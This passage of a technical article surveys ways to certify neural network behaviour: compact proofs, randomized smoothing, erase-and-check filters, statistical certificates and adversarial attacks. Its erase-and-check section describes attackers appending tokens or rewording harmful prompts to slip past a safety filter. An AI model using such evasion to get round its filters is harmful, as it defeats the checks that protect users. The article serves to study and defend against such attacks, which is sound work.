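Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers, and compared the proofs by their length and the tightness of their bounds. A shorter proof has to replace many individual runs with a general argument about how the model works.

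A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose a model receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and always answers correctly:

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 100% |
| Argue that the model is right whenever the largest number leads by at least 2 | 90.9% |
| Argue that the model is right whenever the largest number leads by at least 5 | 74.7% |

The weakest argument still guarantees a useful average accuracy, because each input it cannot resolve lowers the guaranteed figure only slightly. For a worst-case claim, one unresolved input is enough to prevent the proof. Looser reasoning can therefore be enough when the user needs only an average.

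Zhang and colleagues consider this work the closest earlier attempt to certify internal mechanisms, but note that it depends on hand-written facts about one small kind of transformer. Their own method needs no such facts, but relies on sampled estimates in the later layers.

### Guarantees of other kinds

Some methods avoid the relaxation gap by guaranteeing something else:

| Method | What it establishes | What it gives up |
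|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | small changes cannot alter a majority vote over noisy inputs, with high confidence | the original model, which the vote replaces |
| Erase-and-check | a few added tokens cannot hide a prompt that a filter recognizes | protection against rewording |
| Statistical certificate | a limit on the failure rate for randomly drawn prompts, with high confidence | protection against chosen prompts |
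| Attack | a bad input exists, if the attack finds one | any guarantee, if it finds none |

Randomized smoothing adds normally distributed noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most frequent class. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and suppose that a class wins at least a share p of the votes. The class then keeps its majority for every change of Euclidean length below

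σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 · 1.28 = 0.32. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. The boundary starts 1.28 standard deviations away, and the vote is tied when the change has covered that distance.

This calculation doesn't depend on the network's internals, so attention causes no difficulty. But smoothing has its own gap, because the calculation uses only p and the certified radius can therefore be no larger than the flat boundary allows, even if the actual vote is far more stable. The noise is also much larger than the changes it protects against. In 768 coordinates, its typical length is about 28σ, or 22 times the certified radius for p = 0.9. The classifier has to work well under this noise, and every answer takes many runs.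 A majority vote also makes sense for a fixed set of classes but not for free text.

Erase-and-check is a wrapper around a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. It gives the filter the full prompt and every version with up to d tokens removed from the end, and it blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a prompt that the filter recognizes as harmful, one of the versions it checks is the original prompt, so the wrapper blocks it. This proof works for a filter of any size.

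The wrapper needs 21 checks to cover 20 appended tokens, and 4,526 to cover up to three tokens inserted anywhere in a prompt that ends up 30 tokens long. More checks also cause more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a harmless prompt with an independent probability of 1 percent, 21 checks would block 19 percent of harmless prompts. The guarantee also depends on the filter's accuracy, and the filter may not recognize a harmful request that is worded differently.

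Statistical certificates come from testing on random samples. For example, Zhang and colleagues' 60 successes in 60 sentences give a 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate that starts at 94.0 percent, provided the sentences are a random sample of those that matter. As a rule of thumb, if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence, or below 0.1 percent for 3,000 tests.

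Such a test can cover a complete language model of any size, including long answers. But at that limit, a service that receives a million prompts a day could have 1,000 failures a day. Attackers also don't draw prompts at random, and anyone who finds a prompt that appears once in a billion samples can easily reuse it.

Attacks without an upper bound are most useful when they succeed. Ladner and Althoff replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features of several models' stand-ins before and after. In the worst layer of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, the overlap fell to the equivalent of eight or nine shared features out of 20. This result is enough to conclude that an auditor should not rely on those features.

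A failed attack is much weaker evidence, even on tiny problems. Zhang and colleagues tried all 256 corners of the perturbation set for a model with eight input coordinates. In one of 24 cases, this revealed a change in the top token that both random sampling and PGD had missed.

### Where loose bounds still help

A loose bound is enough to prove a claim that has a wide margin. At a radius of 1 percent, the median gap of Ataei's semidefinite bound is 13.5 percent of a head's range of motion, but only 3 percent of the spread between the values the head averages. The bound can therefore be too loose to measure the perturbation's effect and still prove that the output stays well away from a distant value.

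Errors accumulate less in small components. Verifiers can now prove or disprove all the standard properties of the collision avoidance networks, and the exact maximum can be computed for one attention head with a fixed query. A proof about a small controller or filter can be valuable even if the large model next to it is unverified, as long as the safety argument depends only on the small part.

Bounds at small radii are useful when the expected changes are also small. Half-precision numbers keep 11 significant binary digits, so rounding changes a coordinate by at most about 0.05 percent, unless its value is extremely small. The whole vector therefore moves by at most about 0.05 percent of its length, half the smallest radius at which Ataei computed semidefinite bounds for GPT-2's heads. At that radius, the gap is typically about 1 percent of the range of motion. Such a bound could show that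 storing a head's inputs in half precision has little effect on its output, but it would not cover rounding in the rest of the computation.

Loose bounds can also narrow the search for the worst input. If an attack has found an input with an output of 0.2, and a verifier proves that the output stays below 0.15 on some part of the perturbation set, the worst input must be elsewhere. Ataei's branching method discards such parts and uses its remaining time to search the others, even when the bound on the discarded part is loose.
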